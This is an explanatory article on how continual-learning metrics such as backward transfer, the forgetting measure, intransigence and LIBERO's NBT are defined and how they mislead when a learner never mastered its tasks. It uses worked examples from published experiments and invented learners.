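# Backward transfer, forgetting and recovery time in continual learning, and how they mislead when a task was never learned

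## Learning tasks in sequence and the table of scores

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that keep learning while their data change. Researchers usually set it up as a sequence of tasks. The system, called a continual learner, trains on one task and then the next, and generally loses full access to the earlier data as it goes. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines the skill of continual learning as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data. The distribution of the data shifts over time, and new knowledge adds to the old instead of overwriting it.

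Researchers usually grade a continual learner by how far its scores on old tasks drop. Backward transfer, a standard measure of this kind, averages the change in score across earlier tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the whole sequence. This works well enough if the learner mastered its tasks, but if it never did, its scores can't drop far, and it can appear to remember better than a learner that did.

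*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) uses maintenance data from Bosch covering 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration brings new data, but the old ones stay in production, so a model that predicts maintenance needs must learn the new configurations without getting worse at the old ones. Storing all the sensor data and retraining on everything is often infeasible because the machines produce too much. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives tested.

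Most deployed systems avoid the problem by not learning after release. Developers of large language models freeze the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, before releasing it. Once enough new data have built up, developers commonly start again with a fresh network and train it on everything collected so far, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024).

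### Forgetting the old and failing at the new

A neural network normally uses the same weights for all its tasks. Training on task 2 changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, without checking how the changes affect task 1. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 trained simple networks on one set of items and then on another. Performance on the first set fell drastically, even after only a little training on the second. Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the harm might be mild, because the many small weight changes could mostly cancel out in their effect on the older task. McCloskey and Cohen noted that people forget far less under such conditions, and called the effect catastrophic. The rapid, severe loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new is now known as catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network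 can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

The other way to fail is to lose plasticity, the ability to go on learning. This problem took longer to attract attention. Dohare and colleagues paired the 1,000 classes in their version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to make two-way tasks such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on that pair, and moved on to the next. On the early tasks it classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model, and at some training settings it did worse. The later tasks were no harder than the early ones. Forgetting can't explain the decline either, because each test covered only the pair the network had just been trained on.

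Language models also become worse at learning new tasks, but more slowly. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the part that stores the vocabulary) on eight languages, one at a time, in repeated cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and recorded how quickly its errors fell. The two smallest models began to get worse at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters did not begin to do so until after the seventh. Size delays the decline, but the researchers doubt that size alone will prevent it.

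Fixing one of these failures does not necessarily fix the other. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the loss of plasticity in their agents by changing the function each network unit applies to its input. The agents still could not make good use of past experience, because new learning kept interfering with old learning.

Stability, the counterpart of plasticity, is the ability to maintain performance on earlier tasks. Methods that protect old weights often make new learning harder, a conflict known as the stability–plasticity dilemma. Van de Ven and colleagues use an example to show that an average score can't reveal where a learner falls between the two. A fully plastic model that ends with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same 50% average as a completely rigid model with those scores reversed. To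 tell them apart, an evaluator has to record the score on each task and when each test took place.

### Building the table

The standard table of scores comes from *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017). The learner trains on T tasks in sequence, and each task has its own held-out test set. After the learner finishes each task, the experimenter tests it on all T tasks, including those it hasn't trained on yet, and records the scores as a row. The entry R(i,j) is the score on task j after training on task i has finished. An extra row above the first holds the untrained baseline, which is the network's scores at random initialization.

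One of their experiments used 20 tasks made from the same pictures of handwritten digits. In each task a different fixed shuffle scrambled the pixels, and the network had to name the digit, having seen 1,000 training examples once each. These are the scores on the first four tasks for a single network with no protection against forgetting, rounded to two places:

| Time of the test | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
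|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| After task 1 | **0.78** | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| After task 2 | 0.74 | **0.79** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| After task 3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | **0.78** | 0.12 |
| After task 4 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | **0.78** |
| After task 19 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The diagonal, in bold, holds the learned scores R(i,i), each measured just after training on task i. The entries below the diagonal in each column show how the score on that task changed as the network trained on later tasks. Entries above the diagonal are scores on tasks the network has not yet trained on. In this table they stay close to the untrained baseline, so training on one scrambling barely helped with the next. The last row of a complete table holds the final scores R(T,j), and their mean, (1/T) Σ R(T,j), is the average final score. It was 0.60 for this network over all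 20 tasks.

The decline isn't always smooth. After task 5 the score on task 1 went back up from 0.52 to 0.63, although the network had seen no more examples of task 1. Comparing the diagonal with the last row misses such changes. Experimenters can also test during a task, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest adding rows this way until each column becomes a learning curve.

They also tried giving every task its own small network, with a twentieth of the hidden units. In that table, the first column is 0.18 after task 1 and stays at 0.18 in later rows, because later training doesn't change the first network. This score is stable, but it is not far above the 0.09 that the same network scored before training.

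### What the numbers in the cells mean

In classification, the score is usually test accuracy, the fraction of test examples that the learner labels correctly. How good a given accuracy is depends on the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 0.10 for ten equally common digits. The untrained baseline roughly measures the chance level, but it ranged from 0.05 to 0.14 across the 20 scrambled-digit tasks.

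Chance level depends on how the test is set up, even when the images stay the same. Split MNIST, a common benchmark, divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. If the learner is told which task an example belongs to, it chooses between two digits, and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. If it has to choose among all ten, guessing gives 0.10. An accuracy of 0.50 is therefore no better than chance in the first version but well above it in the second. The 88% in the ImageNet experiment should likewise be compared with a chance level of 50%.

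In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more reward, without labels to match. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of table for this setting. Each entry is either the total reward in an episode, rescaled to between 0 and 1, or the success rate, the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches its goal.

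The choice of score matters when rewards are sparse. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) uses MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent has to find objects, fetch keys and open doors. An episode that succeeds after n steps, out of at most m, earns 1 − 0.9·(n/m), and a failed episode earns nothing, however close the agent came. An average reward near zero therefore usually means that the agent never succeeded, though it can look like slow progress. Average reward also combines how often the agent succeeds with how quickly, while success rate measures only how often. In the harder grid worlds, reaching the goal takes a long sequence of correct moves, which an untrained agent will hardly ever make by chance, so chance level is close to 0.

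A score in the table also depends on how the experimenter gets answers from the model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, scored language models through the output layer as sequential training had left it, and again through a fresh classifier fitted to the frozen inner layers. Scores from the original output layer often indicated severe forgetting where the fresh classifier recovered nearly all the performance. For methods that rehearse old data or copy an earlier model's outputs, retraining the output layer alone closed 96–99% of the gap to a model trained on all tasks at once. For plain sequential training, it closed about three quarters. So a fall in a column shows that the model performs worse as it stands, but not that the network has lost the knowledge. This difference matters when studying memory, though it may not matter to someone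 who has to use the model as it stands.

Kim and colleagues note that a classifier often has no outputs for classes it has not yet been trained on. In that case, researchers commonly fill in the baseline row with the accuracy of random guessing instead of a measured score.

### Meeting a task again

Many sequences show each task only once. A revisit is a second period of training on a task from earlier in the sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato noted briefly that a future task may coincide with a past one. Lillo and Cheney's main experiment trained on five MiniGrid tasks in order, then on the same five in the same order again. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used revisits, in repeating cycles of languages. Both experiments used new examples when a task returned, with newly generated grids for MiniGrid and a fresh sample of 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each language, so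 the learner could not rely on memorized examples.

Recovery can be observed only if the sequence revisits tasks. Revisits also complicate the table, because a task trained twice has two scores taken "just after training". If the second visit comes late in the sequence, a high final score may be due more to recent practice than to memory. Any score from such a sequence therefore needs a note of which visit it follows.

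### Three invented learners

Suppose three learners, A, B and C, train on the same four tasks in the same order. The numbers are made up, and chance level is 0 on every task.

| Learner | Score | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Learned | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | |
| A | Final | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| B | Learned | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | |
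| B | Final | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| C | Learned | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | |
| C | Final | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

On task 4 the learned and final scores are the same, because no training follows it.

Which learner remembers best depends on the measure. Learner A has the highest average final score, so someone who needed all four tasks done would pick it. But A also lost the most, with task 1 falling from 0.90 to 0.30. B's scores hardly moved, so ranking the three by how little they dropped would put B at or near the top, although B can't do any of the tasks. C kept almost everything it had learned on tasks 1 and 3, which is what most people would mean by remembering, but it never learned much of tasks 2 and 4.

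"Remembers best" conflates what a learner acquired, what it kept, and how quickly it regains what it lost. Lillo and Cheney draw a similar distinction between failures to acquire, failures to retain, and rapid recovery. The diagonal shows acquisition. A learned all four tasks, C learned two, and B learned essentially none, though these counts depend on the score chosen as the threshold for having learned a task. Comparing the last row with the diagonal shows what a learner kept, but the comparison means much more for A's 0.90 than for B's 0.10.

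These numbers don't measure how quickly a learner recovers. After its final score of 0.30 on task 1, A might relearn the task with a little practice, or it might need as much training as it did the first time. Two learners with identical tables could differ greatly in this respect, so the experimenter has to train them on task 1 again and count how much training each one needs.

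## Backward transfer, forgetting and intransigence as usually defined

The standard measures of forgetting are calculated from the score table, so unlike relearning times, they need no extra training. Each measure averages the differences between pairs of cells, and the choice of cells can determine which learner ranks best.

### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato condensed the table into three numbers. One is average accuracy (ACC), the mean of the final scores in the table's last row.

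Backward transfer is the influence of later training on earlier tasks. For every task except the last, which no other task follows, it takes the final score minus the learned score:

BWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)], with i running from 1 to T − 1.

Forward transfer is the influence of earlier training on tasks still to come. It takes the score on a task just before the learner starts training on it and subtracts the untrained baseline b(i):

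FWT = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(i − 1,i) − b(i)], with i running from 2 to T.

Higher is better for all three. Backward transfer is positive when later training improved performance on earlier tasks on average, and negative when it harmed it.

The scrambled-digit table gives an example if we treat its first four tasks as the whole sequence. The scores on tasks 1 to 3 changed by −0.26, −0.15 and −0.02 between when each task was learned and the end of task 4, so backward transfer is −0.14. The scores on tasks 2 to 4 differed from the baseline by 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 just before training on each task, so forward transfer is negligible, at about 0.01.

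For the three invented learners, the calculation runs as follows:

| Learner | Change on task 1 | Change on task 2 | Change on task 3 | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

B comes first, slightly ahead of C and far ahead of A, although B had almost nothing to lose.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato meant backward transfer to be read alongside average accuracy. If two models have similar average accuracy, they advised preferring the one with larger backward and forward transfer. B's average is 0.08, against 0.54 for A and 0.46 for C, so B's backward transfer would not be considered under that rule. Later work doesn't always keep this condition. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (2026) takes three measures from its benchmark, but its main text concentrates on the forgetting measure and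 leaves the other two to a supplement.

A reader who has both ACC and BWT can recover the average learned score. The learned and final scores are identical on the last task, so

average learned score = ACC − ((T − 1)/T) × BWT.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained a single unprotected network on 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, ACC was 0.53 and BWT was −0.08. With five passes, ACC was 0.43 and BWT was −0.40. By the formula above, the extra passes raised the average learned score from about 0.61 to 0.81, but the network then forgot far more.

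### Forgetting measured from the best past score

A learner's score on a task doesn't necessarily peak right after training on it. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore replaced the learned score with the best score the learner had reached at any earlier stage. After training on task k, the forgetting of an earlier task j is

f(j,k) = max R(l,j) − R(k,j), where the maximum runs over l = 1, …, k − 1.

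The forgetting measure F(k) is the average of f(j,k) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. Lower is better, the reverse of backward transfer.

In their example, a learner scores 0.7 on task 1 right after training on it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three tasks. The forgetting measure gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, regardless of the two middle scores. Chaudhry and colleagues consider it vital that a measure reflect the temporary gain on task 1 from training on task 2.

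The maximum in the forgetting measure is taken over past scores that include the learned score, so at the end of a sequence forgetting is never smaller than −BWT. It exceeds −BWT by the average difference between each task's best past score and its learned score.

That amount can be large enough to change the sign. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, trained image classifiers on streams in which old classes reappear among new ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one version of their system showed 4.3 percentage points of forgetting when measured from the best past score, but a gain of 4.2 points when the same runs were measured from the learned score. On average, the scores ended higher than they had been right after training but lower than their peaks.

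*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) evaluates language models that keep revising a stored memory as they work through tasks. It uses both measures, on the grounds that backward transfer measures the net effect of later updates and misses any ability the model gained and then lost.

Papers also differ in which stages the maximum covers. *Is One Score Enough?* includes the current stage, so forgetting can't fall below zero. Chaudhry and colleagues stop one stage earlier, so their measure is negative if the current score beats every previous one. Their maximum also starts from the first stage, before the learner has trained on task j, whereas *Forget About It* (2025) starts from the stage where the learner trains on that task. The starting stage makes no difference for a network that begins at chance level. But a pretrained model may do well on a task before training on it, and Chaudhry and colleagues'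 version would count a fall from that early score as forgetting.

### Why noise makes the maximum too high

Every score in the table is an estimate from a limited number of test examples or episodes, so some scores come out too high and others too low. The highest of several past scores is likely to be one that came out too high. The current score has had no such selection. Subtracting it from the maximum therefore leaves a positive difference on average, even if the learner's ability never changed. For noisy scores X₁ to Xₘ,

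E[max(X₁, …, Xₘ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₘ]),

where E stands for the expected value.

Suppose a robot learns ten tasks, and its true success rate on the first stays at 0.80 throughout. After each task, the experimenter tests it on 50 new episodes of task 1, so each result has a standard error of about 0.057. The best of the first nine results will average about 0.88 and the tenth will average 0.80, so the robot appears to have forgotten 0.08. Later tasks show less apparent forgetting because the best score is chosen from fewer results. If the true success rate on every task stays at 0.80 once learned, measured forgetting averages roughly 0.06 over the nine earlier tasks, even though the robot has forgotten nothing. Backward transfer would average zero on the same data. With 10,000 test examples per task, the apparent forgetting on task 1 would shrink to about 0.006, so this bias matters most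 in fields like robotics, where tests are expensive and few.

The example assumes that errors at different stages are independent. If the experimenter reuses the same test set, the errors partly coincide and the bias is usually smaller, but the inequality still holds. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), which tracks language models' success on individual prompts during reinforcement learning, points out that forgetting can appear in the data even when the true probability of success never falls.

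Its remedy is to randomly split the test responses from each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, into two halves. One half is used to pick the checkpoint with the best score, and the other to score it. Good luck in the first half then has no effect on the second. On average, the resulting maximum is either correct or too low, so any remaining forgetting is harder to dismiss as noise. The drawback is that each half contains fewer responses.

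### Intransigence and the choice of reference model

None of these measures shows how well the learner acquired new tasks in the first place. For that, Chaudhry and colleagues introduced intransigence, the inability to learn a new task:

I(k) = R*(k) − R(k,k).

Here R*(k) is the score on task k of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. Lower intransigence is better. A negative value means the continual learner did better on the new task than the reference model. Chaudhry and colleagues count this as positive forward transfer.

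If the reference model scored 0.90 on every task given to A, B and C, their average intransigence would be 0.04, 0.80 and 0.40, and B would drop from first place to last. Chaudhry and colleagues expect a trade-off between forgetting and intransigence, in line with the stability–plasticity dilemma.

The joint reference model needs all the old data and a new training run for each task, so Chaudhry and colleagues allow other references where it is impractical. One alternative is a single-task model, a fresh network trained on task k alone, but using it changes what intransigence measures. Against the joint model, intransigence measures how far the learner falls short of a system that had all the data at once. With the single-task model as the reference, it measures whether the earlier tasks helped or hindered the learner on task k, which is closer to the question of plasticity. If the learner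 scores 0.70, the joint model 0.85 and the single-task model 0.65, intransigence is 0.15 against the joint model and −0.05 against the single-task model.

The test format can also bias the comparison. If a classifier has to choose among all the classes seen so far, the joint model must distinguish the new classes from every old one. A single-task model only has to tell the new classes apart, so it may score higher just because its test is easier.

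The joint model is not always an upper limit either. *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks taught by human demonstration, includes a suite of ten tasks with different objects. A network trained on all ten together had a success rate of 0.54. The same kind of network, trained on one task after another with no protection against forgetting, averaged 0.78 on each task while learning it. Its intransigence relative to the joint model would be around −0.24 or lower.

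Benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning commonly use a single-task reference, but they call the result forward transfer. In the version given by Pan and colleagues, AUC(i) is the learner's average score over the whole period of training on task i, and AUC_ref(i) is the same average for a single-task run:

FT(i) = [AUC(i) − AUC_ref(i)] / [1 − AUC_ref(i)].

If the learner averages 0.60 and the single-task run 0.50, forward transfer is 0.20, because the learner gained a fifth of the possible improvement over the single-task run. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) uses this form. This measure increases with both faster learning and a higher final level, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer measures only performance before training on the task starts.

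*LIBERO* defines "forward transfer" differently, as the average success rate on a task while the robot is learning it, with no reference score subtracted. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* uses the term for the learned score. A high value there may reflect easy tasks, so it isn't evidence that earlier tasks helped.

### Different measures under the same name

Names for measures of loss are no more consistent. *LIBERO* uses negative backward transfer (NBT), which compares the learned score with the scores at every later stage:

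NBT(j) = R(j,j) − the average of R(i,j) over i = j + 1, …, T.

The overall figure is the average of NBT(j) across tasks, and higher values mean more forgetting. This form is now common in robot learning. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *Beyond Expert Replay*, where they trained a real robot arm on three tasks in turn: putting an orange on a cutting board, moving slices of starfruit to a plate, and putting an orange in a bowl. The robot's control network also trained on a small store of examples from earlier tasks. Success on the first task was 90% after learning it, 75% after the second task and 20% after the third. In 12 of the last 20 trials, the robot took the orange towards the bowl, although it had been instructed to put it on the board. Success on the second task fell from 95% to 60%.

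For the first task, NBT is 0.90 − (0.75 + 0.20)/2 = 0.425. For the second it is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and the average is 0.388. Yan and colleagues' NBT subtracts only the final score, so it is backward transfer with the sign reversed. On the same robot data it would be (0.70 + 0.35)/2 = 0.525. The *LIBERO* version is more suitable when the robot has to work throughout the sequence, and Yan and colleagues' version when only its final performance matters.

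Papers that follow *LIBERO* still differ in smaller ways. Chen and colleagues divide by T − 1, the number of tasks that have later stages. *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that divides by T, which makes the result 10% smaller for a ten-task sequence.

The learned score may also be the highest of several test results. *LIBERO* tests 11 checkpoints during training on each task and keeps the best one, a rule that *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025) states in full. Unless the experimenter tests the chosen checkpoint again, its score will tend to be too high, and the next test will usually show a loss even if the robot has forgotten nothing.

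**Floors at zero.** Some measures count losses and ignore gains. Pan and colleagues define forgetting on task i as max(R(i,i) − R(T,i), 0) and then average over tasks. If one task loses 0.20 and another gains 0.20, backward transfer is zero but this measure gives 0.10. Ignoring gains is reasonable if a gain on one task can't make up for a loss on another. But the floor is also a maximum, so noise raises the measured forgetting here too. For a robot with a constant success rate of 0.80, tested on 50 new episodes each time, the floored loss averages about 0.03.

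*InstructReplay* (2026) applies such a floor to language models that are learning new facts. It averages the declines on five tests of general ability, each measured from the score before the new training began. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses no floor. It subtracts the final score from the learned score and treats a negative result as backward transfer.

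**Remembering and positive transfer.** Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, wanted measures between 0 and 1 that they could combine into a single score. They averaged R(i,j) − R(j,j) over every pair of an earlier task j and a later stage i, and split the result in two:

Remembering = 1 − |min(BWT, 0)|

Positive backward transfer = max(BWT, 0)

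Here the floor is applied after averaging, so gains and losses cancel first. Remembering can therefore be a perfect 1 even though one task got worse, as with the two equal and opposite changes in the example above. Pooling all the pairs also gives early tasks more weight, because more stages follow them. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of continual learning for analysing malicious software, still splits backward transfer this way.

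In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested image classifiers on photographs uploaded between 2004 and 2014, in chronological order. Their "backward transfer" is the average of the entries below the diagonal, without subtracting the learned score. They chose this for simplicity and to match their version of forward transfer, which averages the entries above the diagonal. One method scored 76.5%, which means that the classifier labelled about three quarters of the images from earlier periods correctly. Under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition, the same number would mean an enormous improvement on old tasks. The method's average learned score was 76.6%, so later training had changed little. A learner like B can't do well on this measure, but a low value could come from poor learning or from forgetting.

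*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) departs further from the original meaning. It defines backward transfer as the share of questions that a model answered wrongly before further training and correctly afterwards, so this measure can't be negative.

### How the measures can disagree

Three more invented learners, X, Y and Z, train on three tasks and score zero on each task until they train on it. The four measures below all exclude the last task.

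| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, after tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80, 0.35, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 |
| Task 2, after tasks 2 and 3 | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Backward transfer (higher is better) | −0.05 | **0.00** | −0.15 |
| Forgetting measure (lower is better) | **0.05** | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| *LIBERO*'s NBT (lower is better) | 0.15 | **−0.05** | 0.10 |
| CLEAR's backward transfer (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.67 | **0.80** |

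The four measures rank the learners in four different orders. Y ranks first on backward transfer because it finished exactly where it started. The forgetting measure also counts Y's fall from its temporary peak of 0.80, which puts X ahead of Y. X nearly lost task 1 in the middle of the sequence and then recovered. Only the last two measures count that slump, and X ranks last on both. Z lost the most by the end, but it still had the highest average score on earlier tasks, so it ranks first when nothing is subtracted.

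A reported figure for "backward transfer" or "forgetting" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Comparing figures from different papers is even riskier, because their sign conventions may differ.

Some recent papers report the average learned score alongside the loss. *Forget About It* calls this score acquisition and includes it so that readers won't mistake poor initial learning for good retention. Fang and colleagues call it plasticity, and their results show why it is useful. They trained a robot model on the *LIBERO* tasks in sequence without rehearsal, once by updating the whole model and once by training only a small set of added weights. NBT was 80 percentage points when they updated the whole model and 67 when they trained only the added weights, so the model appeared to forget less with the added weights. But it also had a lower average learned score (84% against 94%)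 and a slightly lower average final score (11.1% against 12.5%).

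## Why a task that was never learned cannot show forgetting

Learner B ranked first on backward transfer although it could do none of its tasks. Its numbers were invented, but the same thing can happen with real ones. Forgetting is the loss of something a learner once had, so every measure of it starts from a score the learner once reached. If that score was close to the lowest possible value, it could not fall far, whatever happened to the learner's memory.

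### How far a score can fall

Let m be the lowest possible score on a task, which is usually 0 for accuracy or success rate. A final score can't be below m, so

R(i,i) − R(T,i) ≤ R(i,i) − m.

Averaged over the earlier tasks, the loss (−BWT) is at most their average learned score minus m. The forgetting measure has the same bound, with the best past score in place of the learned score.

On their first three tasks, A, B and C had average learned scores of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.63. B's backward transfer therefore could not have been worse than −0.10, while A's was −0.43. Because of this floor effect, B would have had better backward transfer than A even if it had lost everything it learned.

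A small loss is evidence of retention only if the score just after training was high. Suppose each score comes from 20 test episodes. On task 1, C succeeded 18 times just after training and 17 times at the end. An agent that had forgotten the task would rarely succeed, so C's 17 successes are good evidence that it remembered. B succeeded twice just after training and once at the end. An agent with an unchanged success rate of 0.10 would get one success or none in about 39% of such tests, and an agent whose success rate had halved would often do the same, so B's small drop is hardly evidence of either retention or forgetting.

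The lowest score that forgetting is likely to produce isn't always zero. In the two-way version of Split MNIST, guessing gives 0.50, so a network with a learned score of 0.60 could probably lose only 0.10. If the same network has to choose among all ten digits, it may label every old image as one of the newest digits, and its score on the old task can then fall to zero, which is below chance.

Some scores have no worst possible value, so a model that never learned a task can still get worse at it, which would look like forgetting. *The Art of Not Forgetting* (2026) uses such a score, the number of bits a language model needs to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. The study therefore first checks that the model has something to forget. On each of 15 kinds of text, from Shakespeare to Reuters news, the model has to beat a simple table of how often one symbol follows another. It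 did so in all three training runs, by 0.41 to 1.22 bits per byte. This is an easy test to pass, but the study applies it to every method it compares.

Many papers have no such check. *DSCA* (2026), which proposes a way to repeatedly correct models that handle images and text, states that a backward transfer close to zero "implies knowledge retention". That follows only if the model had learned the tasks. The remembering score in *FreeMOCA* has the same problem, since a classifier that learned nothing would get a perfect 1.

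The distortion also affects learners well above the floor. Suppose two learners each lose half of what they learned, one falling from 0.90 to 0.45 and the other from 0.40 to 0.20. Their losses are 0.45 and 0.20, so the weaker learner seems to have the better memory. *Improving Plasticity in Online Continual Learning via Collaborative Learning* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the less plastic learner gets the lower forgetting measure.

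### What the average final score is made of

The formula for recovering the average learned score from ACC and BWT comes from adding up the changes on all the tasks. The last task contributes nothing, so

Σ R(T,i) − Σ R(i,i) = (T − 1) × BWT, where both sums run over all T tasks.

Dividing by T and rearranging gives

average final score = average learned score + ((T − 1)/T) × BWT.

For learner A, the average learned score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.90)/4 = 0.8625, and BWT is −1.30/3 = −0.4333. The right-hand side is 0.8625 − 0.75 × 0.4333 = 0.5375, which rounds to the 0.54 in A's table.

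Papers often call the average learned score "learning accuracy". *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it alongside backward transfer and intransigence. Learning accuracy adds no information beyond ACC and BWT, but it makes a floor effect easy to spot.

The identity also raises a doubt about the advice to prefer, of two models with similar average accuracy, the one with larger backward transfer. If their average final scores are equal, the model with larger backward transfer must have the lower average learned score. Suppose two learners both finish a 20-task sequence with an average score of 0.50. The first has a BWT of 0, so its average learned score was also 0.50. The second has a BWT of −0.40, so its average learned score was 0.88. Someone who needs steady performance might still choose the first. But if the learner mostly has to be good at whatever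 it trained on last, the second is clearly better, even though the advice is to choose the first.

### Two experiments with handwritten digits

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's scrambled-digit experiment compares a single network, which forgets, with a set of separate small networks, which can't. The single network had 100 units in each of its two hidden layers and fell from 0.78 to 0.45 on task 1. The small networks had five units per layer, and the first of them stayed at 0.18.

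Backward transfer was 0.00 for the small networks and −0.20 for the single network, but their average final accuracies were 0.45 and 0.60, respectively. After task 19, the single network scored higher than the small networks on all 19 tasks trained so far. Its accuracy on task 2 had dropped from 0.79 to 0.29, but this was still higher than the small network's accuracy, which had stayed at 0.26 throughout.

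The small networks' average learned score was 0.45, well above the chance level of 0.10, so a floor effect doesn't fully explain their backward transfer of zero. They forgot nothing because later training never changed them. Their learned scores also rose from 0.18 on the first task to 0.57 on the last, probably because each new network started as a copy of the one before it. A backward transfer of zero doesn't show how well the networks learned, why they forgot nothing, or that their learned scores rose.

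More passes through the rotated digits raise the learned scores, so that experiment shows how backward transfer changes as they rise. The table below compares the unprotected network with two methods designed to reduce forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method the paper introduced, stores some examples of each task and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them. The last column is calculated from the identity.

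| Network | Passes | Average final score | BWT | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
| Unprotected | 2 | 0.49 | −0.25 | 0.73 |
| Unprotected | 5 | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.81 |
| EWC | 1 | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.73 |
| EWC | 2 | 0.59 | −0.17 | 0.75 |
| EWC | 5 | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| GEM | 1 | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.81 |
| GEM | 2 | 0.88 | +0.02 | 0.86 |
| GEM | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.91 |

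The paper's formula for backward transfer divides the total change by 19, but dividing by 20 is the only way to get the values printed under its full score tables. If Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculated the values above in the same way, the learned scores shift by at most 0.02.

After five passes, the unprotected network had learned about 0.20 more than after one, so backward transfer should have worsened somewhat. But its average final score also fell by 0.10, which means it lost about 0.30 more in total. Roughly two thirds of that additional loss was extra learning that didn't last, and the rest lowered the network's final score below the one-pass result.

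EWC shows the opposite trend. Its losses shrank as the number of passes grew, and its average final score rose. The average learned score stayed between 0.71 and 0.75, so the improvement came mostly from the network keeping more of what it had learned, rather than having less to lose.

When trained for one pass, EWC learned the tasks to an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the unprotected network. EWC then lost more, with backward transfer of −0.19 against −0.08, but still finished slightly ahead. Backward transfer alone therefore makes the unprotected network appear to forget less, even though EWC is designed to prevent forgetting. The learning rates may partly explain this result. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato searched for the best rate for each method, and in this experiment they used 0.003 for the unprotected network and 0.01 for EWC. A lower rate can limit the damage to old tasks in an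 unprotected network, but the network then learns less of the new ones too.

GEM's results show the same problem at the high end of the scale. Its backward transfer fell from +0.05 to −0.02 as the number of training passes increased, although both its learned and final scores improved. A score can't rise above 1, so later tasks can raise the score on task i by at most 1 − R(i,i), and this limit shrinks as the learner does better at first.

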